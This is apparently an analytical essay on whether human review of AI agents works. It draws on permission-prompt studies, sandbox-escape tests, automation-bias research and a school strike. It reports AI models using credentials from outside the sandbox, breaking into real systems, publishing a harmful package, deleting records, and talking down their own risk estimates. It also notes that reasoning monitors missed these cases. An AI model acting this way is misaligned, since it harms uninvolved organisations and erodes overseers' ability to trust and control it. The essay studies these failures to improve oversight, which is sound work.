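The most direct evidence on how well users check prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew was a study of coding. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran in either case. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. The testers stopped 13.6% of them and the classifier 89%. The article gives enough detail to work out the overlap:

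| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%. Adding a tester after the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same person over time.

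The testers were not working on their own projects. Somebody whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and a better idea of what the command would destroy, so 13.6% may be too low for real users. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study also doesn't show how often testers refused harmless commands.

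Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which alone doesn't prove inattention, because most prompts concern routine commands and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The contrast with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, and can compare what the agent intends with what they want. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring another approach, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure a difference in vigilance.

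Users also switch prompts off. By June 2026, 62% of them had either used the mode without checks or chosen to stop prompts for at least one shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started without checks.

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how serious the harm in each session was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

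Anthropic sells the product it tested. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He wants more independent confirmation of the results and would rather limit the data and tools that agents can reach. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is consistent with the study if people review a few important actions more carefully than they review each of many prompts, but the study didn't test whether they do.

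### What a 13.6% catch rate means for the dataset

In the dataset example, asking is not worthwhile, however doubtful the agent is, unless the reviewer stops more than 20.4% of harmful deletions. The testers' 13.6% and the 17% from early in a session are both below that. If the reviewer is no better than this, the agent should keep the dataset after one clean check and delete it without asking after two.

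That condition assumes each request takes reviewer time worth 0.2. Clicking on a prompt takes a few seconds, so the true figure may be much lower. A catch rate of 13.6% is enough if that time is worth less than about 0.133. The table compares average payoffs when the reviewer stops 13.6% of harmful deletions and approves every harmless one.

| Log checks so far | Deleting alone | Asking, at 0.2 | Asking, at 0.01 | Best choice at 0.01 |
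|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | -4.10 | -3.62 | -3.43 | keep |
| One clean | -0.38 | -0.39 | -0.20 | keep |
| Two clean | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.69 | ask |
| Three clean | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.91 | ask, by a very small margin |

Even cheap prompts make asking worthwhile only after two clean checks, because the reviewer would approve most of the harmful deletions.

Prompts can still be useful. The calculation assumes an agent that has the right payoffs and keeps the dataset when in doubt. An agent rewarded only for freeing storage would delete the dataset without any checks, for an average of -4.10. Even an inattentive reviewer, at 0.2 per request, raises that average to -3.62.

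The classifier's 89% doesn't carry over to this example either. Both figures come from commands that were clearly dangerous as written, so they measure how often a reader notices a visible danger. The command that deletes the dataset looks the same whether or not an audit needs the data, so a classifier that has only the command and the user's request must block it in both cases or allow it in both. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the feature's first announcement, acknowledged that the classifier may allow a risky action if it knows too little about the user's systems. A person who knows about the audit can tell the two cases apart, but only if they read the prompt. If they read one prompt in seven, they can catch at most about 14% of the harmful deletions.

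### How often agents stop and users interrupt

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, before the company introduced auto mode. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and intervening.

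The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic sorted the reasons for 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
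| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users most often interrupted because they knew something the agent didn't, as in the models of private information. Only about one in nine of the agent's own stops was a request for approval. Claude sorted the interruptions and stops by reason, and the figures can't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments. The benchmarks described earlier suggest that agents often fail to stop when they should.

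Watching an agent works best when the user can undo what it has done. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A deletion takes one command, so a user who looks up a minute later can't prevent it. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions through Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, about 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions.

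Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The testers' falling catch rate supports this view for routine commands. It is also a reason to keep prompts rare enough that people still read the ones for irreversible actions.

### Whether models stay inside a weak sandbox

All these layers are easier to maintain if the model doesn't try to get around them. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping, so the right response was usually to stop and report the problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which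 each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used something from outside |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The violation rate fell from 39% to 3.1% within one family of models, so training can evidently change this behaviour a great deal. The remaining 3.1% still amounts to about 56 scenarios. If an agent faced 50 such scenarios, each with an independent 3.1% chance of a violation, it would have a 79% chance of committing at least one. Such scenarios are far rarer in ordinary work, since the test was designed to tempt the models.

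Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was in a test. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that keeps to its permissions when it suspects a test might exceed them when it doesn't, and the 3.1% figure can't rule that out.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's evaluation of this kind, which gives models routine tasks and places something useful outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehaved there far less often than earlier models. That is probably why the rate of reaching outside is so much higher than 3.1%, which counts only cases where the model used what it found there. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model or giving it a tool for reporting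 weaknesses, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. Some violations seem to happen because nobody has told the model where the boundary is, which is easy to fix.

### Withholding permission when evidence is missing

A permission usually lasts until someone withdraws it. The rule that a user saves by choosing not to see a prompt again may still apply months later, when the facts have changed. The *Reconstructive Authority Model* (RAM) is a proposal to abolish lasting permission and work it out afresh before every action:

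authority now = F(evidence now, requested action)

The evidence has three parts: facts the system has confirmed, assumptions the designers have stated, and an acknowledged remainder that nobody can observe. F is a fixed rule that uses no probabilities. It can grant the action, grant a narrower one, refuse, or return "undetermined" when a required fact is missing. The agent must stop in the last two cases.

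In the paper's example, an agent has approval to transfer $10,000. Before the money moves, the user's location changes, another session shows unusual behaviour and a regulator issues an alert. A check that only compares the recorded details with those at the time of approval may find no difference and allow the transfer. RAM requires positive confirmation that the user's identity, behaviour, legal position and circumstances are in order, so it puts the transfer on hold.

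In the dataset example, designers might require the agent to check the logs within the hour before deletion and get confirmation from the dataset's owner. If the owner hasn't replied, the agent must not delete the dataset but may move it to a restorable bin. Two clean checks in the evening would not authorise deletion the next morning, because somebody may have started using the dataset overnight.

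Claude Code already follows this principle in places. If the classifier returns no usable answer, the program blocks the action. A user's approval of a destructive action normally covers that action only once. But if the sandbox can't start, the program shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has changed the setting.

The paper tests its proposal only in a simulation. When the standard check could observe a tenth of the relevant facts, 42.3% of the actions it allowed were invalid. RAM allowed no invalid actions and held up no valid ones at any level of observability. But the simulation's rule requires exactly the facts that make an action valid, so a perfect score follows from the set-up. In real use, a rule that requires too much would stop valid actions, and one that requires a fact nobody can observe would stop the agent permanently. The paper describes that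 as a useful signal that the system needs better monitoring.

The paper also calls the absence of invalid actions an unconditional guarantee, which is too strong. RAM detects that a fact is missing only if someone has listed it as required. For example, if the designers require only a recent log check and the owner's confirmation, and the owner confirms because they have forgotten the yearly audit, every requirement is met and the agent deletes the data.

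## How well people check a model's decisions

Requiring the owner's confirmation protects a dataset only if the owner thinks about the request before answering. People who review a model's output can make two opposite mistakes, and researchers have measured both in medicine, military work and other fields outside software.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the system raised no alert. The owner makes an error of commission by approving the deletion of a dataset in use because the agent recommended it. If the agent marks some datasets as risky and the owner checks only those, the owner makes an error of omission by missing any needed dataset among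 the rest.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which people reject good automated advice in favour of their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

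Automation bias lowers q, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches, and algorithm aversion raises r, the share of harmless actions that a reviewer refuses. Asking a reviewer about the dataset can be worthwhile only if q − r is above 0.204. Suppose a warning makes reviewers more suspicious of every action, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 and r from 0.05 to 0.6. Then q − r falls from 0.45 to 0.2, and asking is no longer worthwhile, however likely the action is to be harmful.

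Experimenters can separate automation bias from an ordinary lack of skill by recording a person's answer before showing the model's, then counting how often people give up a correct answer for a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) discusses this measure for pathology.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet first identified a target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had taken the same test earlier. Automation bias was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. Algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups.

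Cadets learn about AI during their studies, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this helps. The comparison can't show that it does, because the training wasn't randomly assigned. The cadets were also volunteers from a single academy, and they took the test later than the comparison group, when AI tools were more familiar. A twelve-minute survey is very different from combat.

A more accurate model may make people less likely to notice its remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The total number of uncaught errors can still fall. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, 5% of cases end with an uncaught error. If a better model is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch only 13.6% of its errors, the rate at which Anthropic's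 testers stopped dangerous commands, 1.7% of cases do.

### Teams against the better of the two alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The 2024 paper mostly covered AI from before generative models. The team published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, in October 2026.

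| Average effect | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | -0.23 | -0.35 |

The numbers are differences between averages, divided by the typical spread of individual results. If results follow a bell curve, +0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it, and -0.35 means that the average team does better than only about 36% of results from the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The second comparison is based on 171 results and the first on 1,955. The second comparison's 2026 confidence interval runs from -0.52 to -0.18, which includes the 2024 figure, so teams have not clearly got worse.

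The averages hide large differences between the experiments, which account for over 90% of the variation in results in both comparisons, with chance accounting for the rest. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 data showed losses where people made decisions and gains where they created content. The team usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the people, but it did better than either alone when the people were more accurate. This is probably because people who are better at a task can also tell which suggestions to accept. If so, teams will do worse than the AI alone in more tasks as models improve.

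In a recent medical trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 members of the public assessed ten scenarios, naming the disease and a course of treatment. Those who had help from a language model did noticeably worse than the model did alone.

Judging a team against the better of the person and the model is a demanding standard, because an organisation has to know in advance which is better. A hospital that doesn't know may reasonably settle for a team that beats its doctors. But these results undermine the assumption that adding a reviewer to a good model can only help.

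### When the model narrows the choice and a person decides

Most systems in these experiments give advice, and the person has to judge when to trust it. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, remove that judgement. The model limits the actions, and the person must choose from those that remain. This reverses a shield, which limits what the model may do. At each step, the system builds the set as follows:

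1. A trained AI agent scores every available action.
2. The system rescales the scores so that the best action has 1 and the worst has 0.
3. It adds a small random amount W to every score except the best.
4. It keeps the best action and every other action a that satisfies score(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε.

The number ε, between 0 and 1, controls how much choice the person has. Suppose four actions have scores of 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0. With ε at 0.1, the person chooses between the first two. With ε at 1, all four remain and the person chooses without the agent's help. With ε at 0, usually only the action the agent scored highest is left.

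The random amount W prevents a tiny increase in ε from adding an action in many situations at once. Straitouri and colleagues prove that, with W, the average reward varies smoothly with ε, so nearby values give similar results and a search need not try them all. Their search splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and has people play games at the midpoint of each half. It drops any interval whose average reward falls too far behind the best, halves the others and repeats with more games. If the search finds the best ε, the person with the system should do at least as well as the person or the agent alone, since the extremes of the range cover both cases.

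The test was a game about a forest fire on a grid of 10 × 10 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, which becomes burnt ground. Every other burning tile may set its healthy neighbours alight, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 that depends on how many trees the neighbour has. A burning tile burns out after three steps. The reward at each step is minus the number of tiles that catch fire. The agent had trained on 150,000 simulated games. Each of the 1,600 recruits played ten games, with 400 games at each of about 40 values of ε. Players saw the whole grid, but could only select tiles in the set.

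At the best value of ε, around 0.1, players earned a reward 29.65% higher than people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the agent alone. The reward counts lost tiles, so these players presumably lost fewer. If the agent alone would lose 40 tiles, a 2.31% gain would save about one of them.

The large gain over people alone comes mostly from the agent, which was already much better than they were. The small gain over the agent is more interesting, because teams of people and AI usually do worse than the AI alone. Its p-value was 0.01, but the researchers seem to have chosen the best range of ε from the same games, which tends to make a small advantage look slightly larger than it is. The agent saw the same game state as the players, so the players had no extra information. They helped by choosing well among options that the agent rated as nearly equal.

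Straitouri and colleagues tested only one toy task, with the same ε in every situation, and they note that high-stakes uses would need further safety work. The dataset example shows one reason for this. With only two actions, delete and keep, the rescaled scores are always 1 and 0. After two clean log checks, a set with ε at 0.1 would contain only "delete", and a reviewer who remembered the yearly audit could not refuse. If moving the dataset to a restorable bin were a third action worth 0.6, compared with 0.65 for deleting, its rescaled score would be about 0.93, so the reviewer could choose the bin. To let a person stop harm, a designer has to keep a harmless option in every set, whatever score the agent gives it.

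### What a less accurate reviewer can add

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system was right in 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right in 36.1%. In 325 emergency department cases, the system was right in 80.3% and the physicians in 46.8%.

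The physicians worked individually. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, citing TechCrunch, notes that hospitals usually give such hard cases to specialists or teams, whom the study did not include. Most of the accuracy came from the underlying language model, since GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the hard cases.

Suppose one of these physicians reviews the system's diagnoses in 100 hard cases. The system alone is right in 83 and the physician alone in 36. The team is therefore right in 36 cases if the physician overrules the system at every disagreement, and in 83 if the physician never overrules it. To do better than 83, the physician must correct more diagnoses than they spoil. Because the system gets only 17 wrong, the share of wrong diagnoses the physician corrects must be nearly five times the share of right ones they abandon.

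General medical skill is unlikely to produce such selective corrections, but information can. The system obtained its facts from another AI agent that looked them up in existing records. As *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) points out, real care also depends on details that prepared case files leave out. Suppose that in 10 of the 100 cases the patient tells the physician something important that is not in the file, such as a medicine bought abroad:

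| | Cases | System right | Physician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient mentioned a missing fact | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| The file contains everything important | 90 | 81 | 29 |
| Total | 100 | 83 | 36 |

If the physician decides only the ten cases with a missing fact and accepts the system's answer in the rest, the team is right in 81 + 7 = 88 cases. That is five more than the system gets right alone, even though the physician is right less than half as often as the system overall. The physician could do better by typing the missing fact into the system. If the system were then as accurate as in the other cases, it would be right in nine of the ten, and the total would rise to 90.

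The physician has to recognise which cases these are. Each time they wrongly overrule the system in one of the other 90 cases, the team loses 0.58 correct diagnoses on average, so nine such mistakes would cancel the whole gain. Microsoft's comparison can't show how large the advantage is in practice, because the physicians worked on the same prepared cases as the system.

A reviewer who relies on a less accurate source than the agent can also improve the decision about the dataset. After two clean log checks, an agent that deletes the dataset is right 144 times in 145. Suppose the reviewer can consult only the register of needed datasets, which is wrong 20% of the time, or 29 times as often as the agent. If the register lists the dataset as needed, the probability that the dataset is in use rises from 1/145 to 1/37, and keeping it is the better choice. A reviewer who refuses to allow deletion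 in exactly those cases raises the average payoff from 0.65 to 0.73. That gain of 0.08 is less than the 0.2 lost in reviewer time, so it would be better to let the agent read the register itself.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Other accounts put the number of children at about 120.

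*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff prepare targets. The forces struck one target every 86 seconds on average, but staff had prepared target lists beforehand, so this is not the time they spent on each target.

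The Pentagon has not published its findings. The Straits Times wrote in October that the report had been nearly complete for months, and that officials planned to hold it back until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said then that the investigation was still going on. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the results were still not out. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force their release. For now, most of what the public knows about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

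The officials said the site had once belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed a military site. The officials also said that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped staff cut target checks from hours to minutes. No one from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm, which the Pentagon had cut, reviewed the site.

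Palantir said it is not responsible for the data in the system or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing points to a failure of its software, according to Zee News, citing Bloomberg. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that people kept final authority over what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school.

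A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The United States denies this, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports.

If the officials' account is right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was current. Their formal authority to refuse the target gave little protection because their database contained the same mistake as the software. The analyst had the missing fact, but the people who approved the strike did not.

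Reading the same screen more carefully would therefore not have been enough. Recent satellite images could have revealed the school, so a reviewer with time to look at them might have caught the error. Research on time pressure and automation bias has mixed results, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*, and without the Pentagon's report, outsiders cannot tell how much the lack of time mattered compared with the disconnected databases or the staff cuts.

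### What helps people catch errors

One simple improvement is to make corrections easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. A form that lets a reviewer approve with one click but requires a written reason for refusing probably discourages refusals in the same way.

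*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations reduce over-reliance on a model when checking its answer is easy compared with solving the task alone, and can increase over-reliance otherwise. For example, if an agent tells an owner that "this dataset appears to be unused", the owner has nothing to check unless the agent also links to the log and the register, which the owner can check in a minute.

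Explanations also did little against a biased model in a 2023 diagnosis experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A standard model's predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by more than four points. At those rates, a hospital that can't tell whether its model is biased loses accuracy on average if the chance of bias is above roughly 30%.

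*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers also practise on cases with known errors. The evidence for this is indirect. Early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and people are more alert with systems whose accuracy varies. *Data Governance* also advises that overruling the system should not harm a reviewer's career, which is a risk where managers count how many cases each person processes.

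Experiments give more direct support to having people decide before they see the model's recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) calls this the best-studied countermeasure of its kind, and it reduced over-reliance in a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Participants nevertheless preferred and trusted the designs without this step. It also takes longer, because the reviewer does some of the work the model was supposed to save. Before a permanent deletion, the agent could ask the owner to list everyone who uses the dataset and only then show its recommendation, which gives the owner a reason to think of the yearly audit.

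## Why a model's judgement may not be the sole basis for a decision

Suppose an agent deletes an old dataset after three clean log checks. The agent's judgement was the sole basis for the deletion if no rule could have blocked the command, no other record could have contradicted the log and nobody could have refused. Some people object that such decisions will be less accurate, because a model can be wrong in ways that a person would notice. Tests can settle whether this is true for each task. Others object that somebody else has the right to make the decision, such as the team that owns the dataset. This objection would still apply to a model that never made a mistake.

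### When a model misreads its situation

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In these tests a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a target machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, covers seven runs by four models, four of them by Opus 4.7:

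| Model | What it concluded about the systems it reached | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's live database |
| Internal research model | They belonged to a replica of the internet | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
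| Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | Took control of an outside organisation's machine |

Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it ignored. Anthropic showed the outputs from its run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

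The model's stated confidence was also unreliable. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although the evidence had not weakened.

In one of these interviews, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2% without any new evidence. In the dataset example, an agent should hold back if the chance of harm is above about 2%. Going ahead loses 1.55 on average at 5% but gains 0.24 at 1.5%, so the revision would have turned a plan the agent should drop into one it should carry out. Requiring an agent to ask when it has doubts can't prevent this, because the goal of finishing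 the task seems to reduce those doubts.

The evidence also changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, then reran the model from just before it committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which it noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of reruns with or without the edits. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, and in 22% of the reruns with that line, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

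These incidents show that a model's own estimate should not be the last safeguard, but they are weaker evidence for human review. The people who set up the tests also thought the models had no internet access, so a reviewer who relied on the same description would probably have approved the same actions. An automatic check could have supplied the one missing fact about the network.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a separate test, for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5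 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

### An accurate belief with the wrong objective

A model can also read its situation correctly and still do harm. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the company was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its mistake had been about what it was allowed to do.

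The objective can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the designers of the storage agent set the loss from deleting a dataset in use at 5 instead of 50. The agent then deletes whenever the probability that the dataset is in use is below 1/6. Without checking any logs, it puts this probability at 1/10 and expects to gain 0.4 per deletion, while the owners lose 4.10 on average. The 1/10 estimate is correct, so no calibration test would reveal the problem.

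In the security tests, the models' objective was to find the flag. The instructions did not define which systems were off limits or give the models a good way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to end it before turning to an outside machine, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Anthropic reran the internal research model from the moment its target shut down, this time with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, and the model used the command every time. Giving an agent an acceptable way to give up takes much less work than having a person review each of its actions.

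A reviewer is a good defence against a wrong objective only if the reviewer wants something different from what the designers specified. The manager who set the storage target may well approve the agent's deletions, but the team that uses the data would not, which is a reason to ask that team.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

All four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. When Anthropic replayed the part where the internal model tried to work out whether the internet was real, that model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. If three copies each erred independently at that rate, their majority view would be wrong about 84% of the time, so asking three would have been worse than asking one.

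A second model is a weak check on the first if it reads the first one's reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that look for reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which don't receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

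Shared errors also make it more likely that many teams are harmed at once. Suppose 100 teams each have a dataset that only a yearly audit uses. If each team has its own reviewer, with an independent 10% chance of forgetting the audit, about ten teams will lose their data, and almost never more than 20. If all the teams rely on one model that has a 10% chance of overlooking such audits, the average is still ten, but there is a 10% chance that all 100 teams lose their data at once. A company might not recover from that, even if it could recover from ten losses.

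This is an argument for independent checks, but human checks are not always independent, as the outdated database behind the Minab strike suggests. A developer can also correct a model's shared error everywhere at once, whereas 100 reviewers who forget the same thing would each need a reminder.

### Who answers for the decision, and who can contest it

If an agent deletes data that an audit needs, someone has to explain what happened, repair what they can and compensate anyone harmed. A model cannot pay damages or lose a professional licence. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls it reasonable to hold people accountable, because only people can answer to society in a way that serves justice.

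That argument is a reason to have a responsible person or company, but not to have a person approve each action. The owner of a building answers for its lifts, although nobody approves each journey. Responsibility needs to be clear beforehand, and for AI agents it often isn't. After the Claude incidents, Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate if a victim files a criminal complaint, and must indict the offender if an offence is plausible. It is hard to say who the offender would be when a model broke in and no person intended it to.

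People affected by a decision also need a way to contest it. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores to predict whether people will repay. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret and said that its clients make the decisions. The lender would generally not have known how SCHUFA arrived at the score, so she could not find out from either company which fact to dispute.

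Asking the model for its reasons would not fill this gap. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the questioner presented a follow-up question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. A bank customer would have far less information than Anthropic had.

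### The case against requiring a person

The most direct objection to requiring a human decision is that people may be less accurate than the model. In the experiments on reviewers, people often did worse than the model they were checking, and Green (2021) cites evidence that algorithms can predict better than government officials. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the available people, requiring a person to decide means that more patients are misdiagnosed or more applicants are wrongly refused. Those patients and applicants also have grounds for complaint, and telling them that a person made the decision is a poor answer.

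Delay also does harm. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors, so review prevents harm in 1% of cases. If waiting for the reviewer causes equally serious harm in more than 1% of cases, for example because an infection spreads, the review does more harm than good. This objection is strong in an emergency department or during a cyberattack, but weak for the dataset, which can stay in storage for another week with almost no loss.

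A model's decisions may be easier to examine than a person's. Anthropic could rerun its models from the same moment with one fact changed and count how often the outcome changed. Nobody can rerun a loan officer's decision that way, and the officer's explanation of it may be a rationalisation. If a credit agency had to let a court rerun its model with a corrected entry, the applicant might have a stronger appeal than she would against a person's hunch.

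The most serious objection is that a nominal reviewer may take the blame without having real control. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

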